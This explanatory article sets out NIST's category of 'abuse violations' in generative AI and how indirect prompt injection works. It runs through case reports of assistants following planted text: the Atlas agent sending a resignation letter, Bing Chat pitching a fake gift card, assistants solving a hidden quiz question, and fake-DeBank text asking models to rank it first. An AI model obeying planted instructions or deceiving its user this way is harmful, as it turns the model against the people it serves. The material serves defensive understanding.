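# Abuse violations in generative AI: fraud, malware and manipulation

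## How outside text can take control of an AI application

An abuse violation is an attack in which someone repurposes a deployed generative AI application for their own ends, typically by planting instructions in text that the application reads. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) named this class in a taxonomy of attacks on AI and divided it into fraud, malware and manipulation. All three exploit the same weakness in how products built on language models take in text.

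### From a language model to an assistant that prepares payments

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing until it can make a good guess at what comes next in a passage. To answer a question, the model predicts one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and adds it to the passage. It then predicts the next token from the longer passage, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

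A model works from its context, which is all the text it receives before it answers, whoever wrote it. Training gives the model general knowledge of language and the world. Text written after training, such as this morning's post or the question a user has just typed, can affect the answer only if it is in the context.

Most people use a model through an application, a product that combines the model with data it reads and tools it can use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, describes the parts these applications commonly share. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that usually comes first in the context. In the taxonomy's example, the prompt tells the model to be a helpful financial assistant and to answer concisely. Many applications also retrieve documents, a technique called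 retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks what a company earned in a certain quarter, for example, the application searches a store of documents and copies the relevant passages into the context, and the model answers from them. This lets the model use material that did not exist when its training ended.

A tool is ordinary software that the model can use, such as a search engine or a mail program. The model produces only text, so it requests a tool by writing in an agreed format. The software around the model recognises the request, runs the search or opens the message, and adds the result to the context, where it influences what the model writes next. An agent is an application in which the model chooses and carries out actions in this way over several steps.

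Suppose Ruth, the office manager at a small joinery firm, has an email assistant of this kind. It can read her inbox, search the web and prepare payments for her approval. On Monday morning she asks what has come in and whether anything needs paying. The context now holds the system prompt, written by a software company she has never dealt with, then her one-line question, which is the only part she wrote, then the text of thirty emails from thirty senders. If the assistant looks up an unfamiliar supplier, the text of that supplier's web page is added too.

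### Four stages of an indirect prompt injection

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can subvert a model by planting instructions in text that it retrieves. Researchers had at first assumed that the attacker would be the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues called the attack indirect prompt injection, demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat among other systems, and discussed email assistants as one of the targets. NIST's 2024 account of abuse draws heavily on their work.

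*An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example of the mechanism. A web page contains a request that AI tools reply only in emojis, and when a user asks a chatbot about the page, the chatbot replies in emojis. A similar request in a timber merchant's newsletter could affect Ruth's assistant in the same way.

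The attack begins with a third party who controls some material that the application may read. NIST calls this resource control, the ability to change documents, web pages or other material that a model takes in while it is in use. Anyone can send Ruth an email, so the timber merchant needs no password, no access to her assistant and no knowledge of which model it runs on. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and web pages as places where the agent in the company's Atlas browser may encounter instructions from strangers.

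Next, the application reads the material, which may be days after it was planted. The material has no effect until then. Ruth sets this off without doing anything careless. She asks her usual Monday question, and the application copies the newsletter into the context with the rest of the mail.

The model may then treat part of the newsletter as an instruction. If it works as Ruth wants, it reports that the merchant has new prices for oak, and perhaps that the newsletter contains an odd request about emojis. If it follows the request, it treats a sentence from the newsletter as though Ruth had typed it. The outcome depends on the model, the wording and whatever else is in the context.

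Finally, the application follows the planted instruction when it answers or acts, and Ruth gets a row of emojis instead of her summary. The 2024 edition of the taxonomy distinguishes two outcomes. The instruction may spoil the primary task, which is what the user asked for, as in Ruth's case. More commonly, according to NIST, it adds a side task, an extra job the attacker wants done. Side tasks are harder to notice because Ruth may still get a good summary.

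OpenAI found a case with all four stages in its own product, the Atlas agent. The company had trained a model to attack the agent and find its weaknesses, and this automated attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for a draft of an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. It never wrote the out-of-office reply. OpenAI used the case to strengthen the agent's defences, then published it in December 2025. The attack was a demonstration and nobody lost a job, but it worked during a routine task like Ruth's, in a product that was already in public use.

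### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

A new clerk opening Ruth's post would not take orders from a newsletter. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) has a short formula that helps to explain why a model might. Write p for the prompt that describes the task, d for the outside data and F for the model. The application computes

F(p || d)

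where the two upright bars mean that it joins d to the end of p to make a single string. The example in the paper is an agent that repairs software. Here p tells the agent to inspect a bug report and fix the relevant problems, and d is the report, which a stranger may have written. The join leaves no seam. If the report contains a sentence in the imperative, the string has one more imperative sentence in it, and nothing in the operation prevents a stranger from writing one. In Ruth's office, p is the system prompt together with her question, and d is the thirty emails.

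Developers label each part of a current model's context as the system prompt, the user's message, the model's own earlier output or the result of a tool. They also train models to rank the system prompt above the user and to treat tool results as information that carries no authority. An email that Ruth's assistant fetches would be labeled as a tool result. If the labels worked as intended, the emoji request would always fail.

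*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigated why a model can mistake the source of a text despite the label marking it. The researchers wrapped ordinary passages of web text in each source label and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity which label was present. Because the wording stayed the same, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect on that activity. The researchers then tested the classifiers on text whose style and label disagreed. A passage that read like a user's message but was labeled as a tool result registered within the model mostly as a user's message. Style and label evidently feed the same internal signal, and style has the stronger effect.

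The measurement also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Classifiers of this sort need access to a model's internals. Outside researchers generally have that access only for openly released models, so the explanation is partly an inference for closed commercial ones.

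Models with near-perfect scores on standard security tests still fail when skilled people attack them by hand. According to Ye and colleagues, a model can ignore a planted instruction for either of two reasons. It may recognise that the text came from a web page, which would protect it however the instruction was worded. Or it may have learnt what common attacks look like, which protects it only against attacks similar to those in its training. They think current defences rely mostly on familiarity with known attacks, which would explain the failures.

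### The comparison with SQL injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and was borrowed from a much older attack on databases. According to Rossi and colleagues, the company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May of that year, and a demonstration on Twitter in September made it widely known.

Programs use a language called SQL to give commands to a database. A website that asks for a surname may build its command by inserting whatever the visitor types into a template that means "find the customer called ...". A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can add a command of their own. The database then runs that command, which may expose or delete records.

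NIST compared prompt injection to SQL injection in both editions. In 2024 it wrote that retrieval blurs the channels for data and instructions in a way "similar to decades-old SQL injection attacks". Vassilev and colleagues repeat the comparison in 2025 and trace many of these applications' weaknesses to the lack of separate channels. The diagnosis is sound, because in both attacks a system accepts text as data and part of the text ends up working as a command. David C accepts this similarity in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The article's example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score each CV against a job's requirements, where one candidate's CV contains an instruction to approve it.

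Unlike prompt injection, SQL injection has a complete remedy, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the contents of the gap separately, marked as a value. The database then treats whatever is in the gap only as a value, so if a visitor types SQL into the surname box, it searches for a customer with that text as their surname. Programmers sometimes forget to use these queries, but someone can find and correct that mistake, and the protection is then back to 100%, as the software developer Simon Willison has put it.

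Nobody can do the same for a language model. A database has separate machinery for carrying out commands and for handling values, so a programmer can send the visitor's text to the part that handles values. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, observes that other old attacks of this family have remedies of the same type, including processors that tag areas of memory by purpose. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token from the tokens so far, and it applies this to both the system prompt and the timber merchant's newsletter. In David C's phrase, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to give priority to real instructions, or marking outside text as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not contain.

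Willison (2022) had reached much the same view in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, written within days of the first public demonstrations. SQL injection can be stopped by correcting errors of syntax, but plain language has no formal syntax to correct. Willison still hoped that model makers would offer a clean separation between instructions and input. The role labels are an attempt at this, and the experiments by Ye and colleagues show how far it falls short.

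A database and an AI assistant also use data differently. A database can store a surname or match it against others without interpreting it, but Ruth's assistant is useful only if the emails affect what it does. An invoice, for example, supplies the amount and account number for a payment. If Ruth tells the assistant to do whatever her colleague Anna asks in her last message, then Anna's message really is a set of instructions. A filter that removed every request from the emails would also remove most of the assistant's work.

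Partial protection is also of limited value, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. Willison (2025) argues that if the measures against SQL injection had been only 99% effective, nothing people do online with SQL databases would be safe. Prompt injection can be attempted by anyone who can write a sentence. The 2022 article adds that a developer who upgrades to a new model has to restart testing, because the new model may interpret the same words differently.

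This doesn't prove that the problem is unsolvable. David C writes that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection, and the argument concerns models as they now work. NIST never suggested that the database remedy would carry over, and its 2024 edition states that no comprehensive or foolproof solution exists. The risk is that security engineers who know SQL injection has a fix may assume prompt injection has one too, and look for an equivalent product to buy.

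David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The timber merchant has no authority over Ruth's inbox or payments, but uses hers through her assistant. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that whoever deploys one should limit the damage the confusion can do. The history of SQL injection is a warning, because people first described it in the 1990s but the attacks peaked around 2010, when a great many websites depended on databases and few had protected them.

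### Who writes the text and who suffers

In a direct prompt injection, the application's own user types text that overrides the application's instructions. Ruth might do this out of curiosity, to make the assistant reveal its system prompt. She needs only what NIST calls query access, the ability to put questions to the model. An indirect injection instead requires resource control, the ability to change material the model will read, and the attacker never has to use the application.

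The victims usually differ as well. When a user attacks directly, the attack often harms the company that runs the application, by defeating its restrictions or leaking its confidential instructions. Vassilev and colleagues note that an indirect injection in many cases harms the primary user, so the assistant harms Ruth, the person it serves.

Authorship is the more dependable of the two tests. Willison recounts an early case in which a Twitter bot that posted about remote work replied to members of the public, and one of them got it to accuse a US senator of being a notorious serial killer. The attacker was talking to the bot directly, but the people affected were the senator and the bot's embarrassed owner. The candidate with the doctored CV, by contrast, wrote text for a system that only the recruiter uses, and the harm falls on the recruiter and any better candidate who misses the interview.

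People commonly call a direct injection a jailbreak when it aims to produce output that the developer has forbidden, but usage is not settled. Willison (2024) objected that NIST had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 NIST edition uses a broader category, direct prompting attacks, which includes jailbreaks and has direct prompt injection as one subset. The dispute matters little for abuse violations, because the 2024 definition ties them to indirect injection.

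### What the application may do sets the damage

If Ruth's assistant can only answer questions about her messages, the worst result of the same planted email is a bad answer, and the attack succeeds only if she believes it. A false summary might still lead her to pay a bill she does not owe. Greshake and colleagues warned that such manipulation is more likely to succeed because these systems sound confident and people habitually rely on them.

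If the assistant can also search the web and open older messages, an attacker can reach more of the firm's information. If it can prepare payments, it may add a false one to the genuine payments in Ruth's approval queue, with a plausible note about what the money is for. How well her approval protects the firm then depends on how carefully she checks, and she got the assistant so that she could check less. If the assistant could send payments by itself, the theft would happen at stage four.

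CyberScoop made the same comparison in general terms, observing that a tool with access to email, documents and web services can become a more valuable target than a chatbot that only answers questions. David C's rule for estimating the upper limit of the harm is to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. That limit is high for a browser agent. OpenAI writes that its agent can take many of the actions a user can take in a browser, so a successful attack could in principle include forwarding a sensitive email, sending money, or editing and deleting files.

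The number of steps an application takes also matters. A user can read a chatbot's bad answer and stop there. But an agent adds the result of each step to its context, which helps determine the next step, so one planted email can keep influencing the work long after the agent has opened it. OpenAI's automated attacker steered the Atlas agent through harmful sequences of tens, and even hundreds, of steps.

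Security specialists sort attacks by the property of the system they damage, as does NIST's taxonomy. An attack on availability disrupts timely and consistent use of the system. An attack on integrity makes the system perform its task wrongly, in the way the attacker wants. An attack on privacy gives the attacker restricted information that the system holds or can reach. In Ruth's case, an availability attack might stop the assistant from finishing the summary, an integrity attack might make it leave out an overdue bill, and a privacy attack might let a stranger read the firm's client list. In 2024 NIST added abuse as a fourth attacker goal, for attacks that repurpose a system to achieve the attacker's objectives.

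### The same flaw in the agents of 2026

Models became far more capable between the Bing Chat demonstrations and the end of 2026, but prompt injection remained a weakness. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported from Infosecurity Europe, a London security conference, that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that ranks the most serious software risks, had called it an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI. OpenAI had conceded six months earlier that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", even though it sells a browser agent and has a strong commercial reason to claim the opposite.

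For *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) ran a harmless test in November on two current assistants, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Howard gave each an algebra quiz and asked for complete worked answers. The printed page had five questions, but one version of the file also contained a sixth that human readers could not see. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway.

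A test of two assistants on one quiz is too small to show how often assistants follow planted text. The request for complete answers also made it easy to treat the extra problem as part of the job. This makes the test instructive, because the planted text added to the user's task without contradicting it, and an assistant checking for commands that conflict with the user's wishes would have found none.

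Security companies were also finding text that real attackers had planted. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that Zscaler had found websites with text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described Barracuda's discovery of messages designed to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

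*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the campaign closest to Ruth's office. On 22 October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed fake invoices for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers, that also carried instructions for any agent that might be reading the mail. The human reader saw an ordinary invoice fraud. These discoveries show that attackers now carry out the first stage and are aiming at agents that can make payments, but they don't show that an agent paid. The evidence for the later stages comes mainly from tests such as Howard's and OpenAI's, and how often all four stages occur together in real attacks still needs to be measured.

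Some reports of hijacked agents concern a fault other than prompt injection. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped four pieces of research from July 2026 under one shared flaw, but the first involved no planted text. Manifold Security had found that other browser extensions could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read a user's email, documents and calendar, because the assistant did not check whether a click had come from the user. The result might look like a prompt injection to the user, but the cause was a missing check in ordinary software, which a programmer can add.

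## What counts as an abuse violation

### From six threats to three categories

NIST based the class largely on a list by Greshake and colleagues, who adapted existing classifications of cyber threats to indirect prompt injection and arrived at six categories. They sorted by threat rather than technique so that the list would stay useful as techniques and models improved.

All six could happen in Ruth's office. In information gathering, the assistant leaks her data or gets her to reveal it in conversation. In fraud, it helps someone cheat her, for example by recommending a scam website as trustworthy. Intrusion means an attacker gains unauthorised control of the assistant or connected systems. Malware covers links to harmful software and prompts that spread between applications like a computer worm. Manipulated content might be a false summary, a missing source or an advertisement that Ruth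 takes for neutral advice. Loss of availability means the assistant becomes slow or useless, or loses one function, such as search.

Vassilev and colleagues, who wrote the January 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy and the 2025 edition, divided these threats among four attacker goals. Loss of availability became the availability violations. They placed information gathering under privacy and kept its name. Fraud, malware and manipulated content became the three categories of abuse. They renamed manipulated content "manipulation", a name that also appears among the integrity violations.

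NIST's scheme has no separate heading for intrusion, under abuse or anywhere else. Its examples of intrusion are under privacy, in an entry called unauthorised disclosure, which mentions attackers who gain access to systems by making a model call other software or suggest malicious code. The entry is a poor fit because an attacker can take control of a model without causing it to disclose anything. In one of the intrusion tests by Greshake and colleagues, a simulated assistant under outside control disclosed nothing and simply answered its user in a pirate accent. Someone with that control over Ruth's assistant could read her mail, but could also delete it or write to her customers in her name. Under NIST's scheme, the right category for an intrusion depends on what the attacker does after gaining control.

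### Two definitions in one document

The 2024 edition defines abuse twice. In section 3.1.2, a general account of attackers' goals, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that abuse occurs when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". Their examples are using a model to promote hate speech, generate media that incites violence, and create text, images or malicious code for a cyberattack. This definition is broad because it doesn't restrict who the attacker is or how the attack works, so it covers someone who persuades a chatbot to write a racist pamphlet.

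Section 3.4.4, on indirect prompt injection, has almost the same sentence but adds a condition at the end, "by way of indirect prompt injection". This condition excludes the author of the pamphlet, who typed the request directly. The section on direct prompt injection also uses "abuse" for jailbreaks that produce things like propaganda, malware or phishing messages, a use that fits only the broad definition.

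On 20 March 2024, the lead author presented the taxonomy to a US government advisory board on security and privacy. The slides, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2024), place abuse under attacks based on indirect prompt injection, which is the narrow definition. But they also add deep fakes that impersonate people to the examples of fraud, and a deep fake needs no planted text. In the slide on remedies, Vassilev called for major changes in how society governs social media. Those changes might help against large amounts of AI-written propaganda but would do little about an email addressed to Ruth's assistant.

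Readers who relied on the document tended to adopt the broad definition. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* described abuse as the "weaponization" of AI tools to generate malicious content, such as phishing emails and malware code. Robust Intelligence, the security company that employed two of the document's co-authors, similarly described it as creating harmful media or content that supports cyberattacks.

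NIST gave a third description in its news release of 4 January 2024, which other outlets followed. It described an abuse attack as one that inserts incorrect information into a source, such as a web page, that an AI then absorbs. Wodecki (2024) repeated this almost unchanged in *NIST Creates Cybersecurity Playbook for Generative AI*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Fortifies Chatbots and Self-Driving Cars Against Digital Threats* also repeated it, then listed direct prompt injection and attacks on the AI supply chain as forms of abuse.

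SecurityWeek's *NIST: No Silver Bullet Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* and ITPro's *Hackers are deliberately "poisoning" AI systems to make them malfunction* both described abuse as an attack on training data. NIST's word "absorbs" may have caused this misreading, although its next sentence contrasted abuse with the poisoning of training data. None of these six accounts defined abuse as requiring indirect prompt injection.

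One argument for the broad definition is that counting only hijacked applications would have missed most of the harm people were doing with AI in 2023 and 2024. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) examined reported cases and found that attacks on generative AI systems themselves in those years came mostly from research demonstrations and testing.

The narrow definition is more useful for defence because it separates two problems that need different remedies. When a user asks a chatbot for a phishing email, the company's opponent is its own customer, and the company can train the model to refuse. When instructions planted in a newsletter redirect Ruth's assistant, the company and the customer are on the same side. The instructions may also be for something ordinary, such as preparing a payment, which the assistant should do if Ruth asks. Training it to refuse payments would make it useless to her.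 From here on, "abuse violation" has the narrow meaning, and "misuse" means harmful use by an application's own user.

### A system with an intended use

Under the narrow definition, an abuse violation is an attack in which an outsider uses planted text to redirect a system from its intended use toward the outsider's own objective.

Ruth's assistant is intended to summarise her mail and prepare payments. A criminal who uses a model sold or set up for scams hasn't hijacked an application like hers. When a buyer has WormGPT write a scam, the product does what its seller offered it for. When a criminal downloads an openly released model and sets it up to write scams, that installation has only the purpose the criminal gave it, even if the developer's licence forbids this. The people who receive the scams are still victims of fraud that AI helped to write. SC Media did count WormGPT and FraudGPT,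 which sellers advertised in online hacking circles, as part of the abuse category.

Vassilev and colleagues described abuse as specific to generative AI, but the idea of repurposing a model is older. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018) demonstrated that an attacker could make a trained network perform a task the attacker chose, and mentioned AI assistants turned into spies or spam bots as a possible consequence. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) included reprogramming in a list of eleven intentional failures, compiled at Microsoft and Harvard for engineers, lawyers and policymakers. Their example was an image classifier that researchers had repurposed to count squares. They also cited a hypothetical case in which an attacker creates spam accounts by using an online photo service's image recognition to solve the puzzles that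 block automated sign-ups.

Siva Kumar and colleagues observed that an attacker who reprograms a model breaks no access rule, because the attacker sends queries just as a legitimate user does. Reprogramming also falls outside the narrow definition of abuse, because the attacker deals with the system directly rather than through a third party's document. Generative AI mostly lowered the skill required. The 2018 attack depended on a special training procedure, whereas Greshake and colleagues noted that prompt injection needs less technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model.

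### An outsider who redirects it

A user who jailbreaks a commercial chatbot to write phishing emails is using a product with a legitimate purpose for one its maker would reject, and strangers may lose money. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes attacks like this as misuse. It mentions prompts that make a system ignore its safeguards, as well as malicious instructions disguised as harmless requests.

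This is misuse rather than an abuse violation in the narrow sense, because the attacker is the person the chatbot is there to serve. If the user sends one of those emails to Ruth, she faces an ordinary phishing attempt, perhaps better written than most. But if the email also contains an instruction that her assistant follows, the same user has also committed an abuse violation, because they have redirected her application as an outsider.

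An outsider in this sense can work at the same firm as the user. Suppose Ruth's colleague Anna writes a progress report that the assistant will summarise, and includes an instruction to describe her project favourably. Anna is an outsider here because she has no authority over the summary. If Ruth had told the assistant to follow any instructions in Anna's report, Anna would have had that authority and there would be no attack. The software company that supplies the assistant is not an outsider either. If it designed the product to favour suppliers who pay it commission, Ruth would have good reason to complain about the product's design, but there would be no attack by an outsider.

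Several other classifications don't make this distinction. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) puts prompt injection, jailbreaking, deepfakes and "shadow AI" (staff using AI tools their employer has not approved) in a single domain called misuse. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, puts making an agent carry out unauthorised transactions and using it to write phishing or scam text under one attacker goal.

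Grouping attacks by type of loss makes sense for an insurer adding up claims, but Ruth needs to know whether the danger comes from somebody else's AI or her own. Against a scammer's chatbot, she can only be careful about what she believes, while with her own assistant she can also limit what it is allowed to do.

### An objective of the outsider's own

An abuse violation requires an objective, so accidents do not count. For example, a supplier's web page might tell customers to ignore last month's prices, and an assistant might misread this as an order to leave prices out of its summary. This is a malfunction, because the supplier was not trying to make the assistant do anything. Greshake and colleagues noted that retrieved text had already accidentally triggered unwanted behaviour in chatbots, and Vassilev and colleagues excluded unintentional faults from their taxonomy.

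An attack can be an abuse violation even if its objective isn't criminal. For example, a hotel might plant a request for AI travel assistants to recommend it because it wants more bookings. Greshake and colleagues include undisclosed advertising among their examples of manipulated content. The hotel's attack counts even if the guest enjoys the stay, because the guest asked for the assistant's best recommendation and instead got the one the hotel wanted it to give.

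Researchers who plant text to test an application also have an objective, which is to find the weakness before somebody else does. OpenAI's automated attacker met all the other conditions for an abuse violation when it got the Atlas agent to send a resignation letter. Such a test is best described as a demonstration of an abuse violation, because it is evidence that the attack can work but not that anyone has used it for gain.

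### Planted text as the means

Indirect prompt injection works through material that the application reads while it is in use. If a thief steals Ruth's password and tells her assistant to make a payment, the thief has redirected the application for their own ends, but this is a separate kind of attack because the thief impersonated her and planted nothing in that material. Corrupting a model's training data is also a separate kind of attack, despite the accounts in SecurityWeek and ITPro, because it happens before the application is in use.

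A harder case is a customer who talks a shop's chatbot into granting a refund that the shop doesn't owe. The customer has no authority over refunds and redirects the chatbot from its intended use for personal gain. But the narrow definition excludes this attack because the customer types the text directly. The attack would qualify if the customer put the same words in a letter of complaint that the shop's assistant later read. The distinction depends only on how the text reaches the model, which is awkward here because the shop loses the same amount of money either way.

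In the reverse case, a user delivers an attacker's text. Greshake and colleagues describe people who copy a passage from a website into a chatbot without realising that it contains an attacker's instructions. The user pastes the text, but an outsider wrote it and planted it where the user would find it. Who wrote the text is again a better test than who delivered it, so this counts as an abuse violation.

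False information without any instruction is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a fraudster sends Ruth a bill for oak that never arrived, and her assistant adds it to the approval queue. A human clerk might make the same mistake. The description in NIST's news release mentions incorrect information, so it seems to cover this case. The narrow definition does not, because an injection needs text that works as an instruction. Real messages can combine false information with instructions, as the fake invoices that Sublime Security observed did. The false bill alone was not abuse, but an agent that obeyed the instructions sent with it would have completed an abuse violation.

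### Does every attack serve the attacker's objectives?

An obvious objection is that the phrase "their own objectives" doesn't distinguish abuse from other attacks. A competitor who freezes Ruth's assistant on the day a tender is due wants the contract, and a thief who copies her client list wants to sell it. Yet NIST classes the first attack under availability and the second under privacy. If having an objective were enough, abuse would include every other class.

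The earlier part of the definition requires the attacker to repurpose the system's intended use, so in an abuse violation the attacker needs the application to work and benefits when it works well. If Ruth's assistant writes clearly and has information about her suppliers, it can give a very convincing reason for a false payment. The competitor gains nothing from these abilities and would benefit just as much if the assistant crashed. None of the availability attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list depend on the application working well. They include slowing a model down with pointless work, leaving it unable to produce text, and blocking its search function.

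Vassilev's slides describe abuse violations as harms that appear in the context of a model's use and are generally not features of the model. The ability to write persuasively is welcome in an assistant that drafts Ruth's sales letters, but it becomes harmful when an outsider decides whom the assistant should persuade, and of what. This distinction also helps classify the emoji newsletter. It resembles an availability attack more than abuse, because its main effect was to deprive Ruth of her summary and the timber merchant had no use for the emojis.

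The answer works less well for privacy, because an assistant that finds the client list among thousands of messages and sends it to a stranger is also doing something it does well. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated two attacks on Bing Chat that relied on much the same skill. In one, which they called information gathering, the chatbot tried to coax a user into revealing a real name. In the other, which they called fraud, it tried to lure the user into giving up account details. In NIST's scheme, the first belongs under privacy and the second under abuse. But their descriptions of both threats mention stolen credentials, such as passwords, which are private information and also what a fraudster needs to take the money.

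Abuse is therefore easy to tell from loss of availability, but its boundary with privacy depends on what the attacker takes and why. This complicates counting attacks, because two careful people could file the same stolen password under different goals. In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues did not use a fourth goal and classed reprogramming as an attack on integrity and availability. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) sorts attacks by technical method instead, and objects to overlaps in the March 2025 edition, which no longer lists abuse among its objectives.

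### The three categories and their examples

Vassilev and colleagues listed six example techniques without assigning them to categories. The assignments in this table come from Vassilev's slides.

| Category | What the 2024 entry contains | Example techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | One sentence about "dual-use risks" and no definition | *Phishing*: the application helps to create scams and spread them. *Masquerading*: it presents a false request as an official one from a service provider, or recommends a fraudulent website as trusted. |
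| Malware | Malicious links suggested to users, and prompts that themselves act as malware | *Spreading malware*: the application persuades users to visit pages that infect their computers. *Spreading injections*: it passes a planted prompt on to other applications. |
| Manipulation | Disinformation, hidden information and wrong summaries | *Historical distortion*: it gives a false account of the past, as when Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. *Marginally related context prompting*: a description of somebody's political outlook slants its answers on subjects the description never mentions. |

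The malware category is wider than the everyday meaning of the word because it includes prompts, which are only text. Greshake and colleagues justified this by comparing a model to a computer and a prompt to a program that runs on it. Vassilev headed the category "malware generation", but neither technique in it involves generating malware. A user who asks a chatbot to write a virus is misusing it, but that request falls under the broad definition of abuse, not this category.

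The entry for fraud consists of a remark that progress in models that follow instructions has brought "simultaneous advances in dual-use risks". A dual-use technology can serve both good and harmful purposes. Language models fit that description, but the remark doesn't explain what fraud is, who deceives whom, or what the attacker hopes to get.

Greshake and colleagues had been much more specific under the same heading. They described applications that recommend scam websites or ask users for their passwords, and suggested that people might trust a search engine's answer more than a phishing email. NIST keeps much of this in its examples of phishing and masquerading, so a reader can infer a meaning from them.

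Those examples all involve deceiving a person. But if Ruth let her assistant send payments without approval, an attacker could use a planted instruction to take the firm's money without deceiving her. A usable definition has to include this case, so fraud, as a category of abuse, means deceiving a person through the application, or deceiving the application itself, to obtain money, goods or credentials.

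## Fraud through AI applications

The two forms of fraud differ in whether the attacker deceives the user or the application. To deceive the user, an attacker might have Ruth's assistant tell her that the timber merchant has changed its bank account, so that she sends the next payment to the wrong account. If the assistant has permission to make payments, the attacker can instead trick it into paying a false bill that Ruth never sees. Attackers can also trick an application into approving something. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a case of planted text aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements.

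Ruth can phone the merchant before paying if she sees the lie herself, but if it goes only to her assistant, she is protected only by whatever payment limits she, the software company or the bank has set.

### A gift card offer in Bing Chat

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed how a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat deceive a user. The chatbot could appear in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and read the page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in a page on their own computer, where the public could not come across them. These instructions gave the chatbot the goal of convincing the user that they had won a free Amazon gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. In a real attack, a link from the chatbot would lead to a fake sign-in page that collected the user's password.

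The researchers did not specify how Bing Chat should persuade the user. The chatbot added its own sales pressure, writing "Hurry up, this offer is valid only for a limited time" and urging the user not to miss the treat. In their related test, the chatbot tried to learn a user's real name. The conversation began with a question about tomorrow's weather, and the chatbot then moved on to the user's plans and then their job. It could return to the name if the user had not given it.

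A hijacked assistant can adapt its story to each of the victim's replies, while the text of a phishing email is fixed before the victim responds. The attacker also does not have to write the assistant's story.

Greshake and colleagues published examples of the chatbot's output but gave no success rate. The user in their test was a researcher who knew about the trick. The test therefore shows that a widely used chatbot would make a fraudulent offer on a stranger's behalf, but not how many people would have accepted it.

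### Why people may believe an assistant

Greshake and colleagues expected that people, having no experience of fraud through an assistant, would be less wary of one than of a phishing email. Another reason to expect this is that users ask for an assistant's answer, whereas a stranger's email arrives unasked and most office workers have had some training about such emails. The answer also often has sources attached, and it comes from a product that has probably been right recently. If an assistant reports that an invoice looks genuine, the user may also assume that it has checked.

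Greshake and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would give some people a false request by email and others the same request from an assistant, then compare how many complied. The nearest evidence from 2026 concerns an earlier step, which is whether an application will pass on the false request at all.

The security company Zscaler found a website impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site included text telling AI systems that it was the genuine DeBank and that they should rank it first, an attempt at what NIST calls masquerading. Zscaler reported testing the site on 26 models. None accepted it when they could compare it with the official DeBank site. Without the official site, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked the fake as legitimate when it appeared among other web pages, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it appeared alone. Zscaler did not identify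 anyone who had lost money through the site.

Trusting an assistant is also reasonable. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could recognize scams by having them browse rebuilt copies of real scam websites. The models identified 97% of the scam sites and wrongly flagged between 0% and 9% of legitimate ones, depending on the model. The scam sites contained lies meant for human readers but no instructions aimed at a model. Ruth might do well to ask her assistant about an unfamiliar supplier, but an attacker who plants an instruction for the assistant exploits the trust it has earned through this good record.

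### Web pages that charge agents a fee

Zscaler also found a page meant to take money from the agent directly. It was disguised as documentation for a piece of programming software. A programmer's agent trying to fix an error might find the page in a search and read that the cause was a missing licence and that a developer licence cost $3. The page accepted payment by card or in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and issued a worthless key in return. It showed the same demand to human developers, so the scammer could profit from them too.

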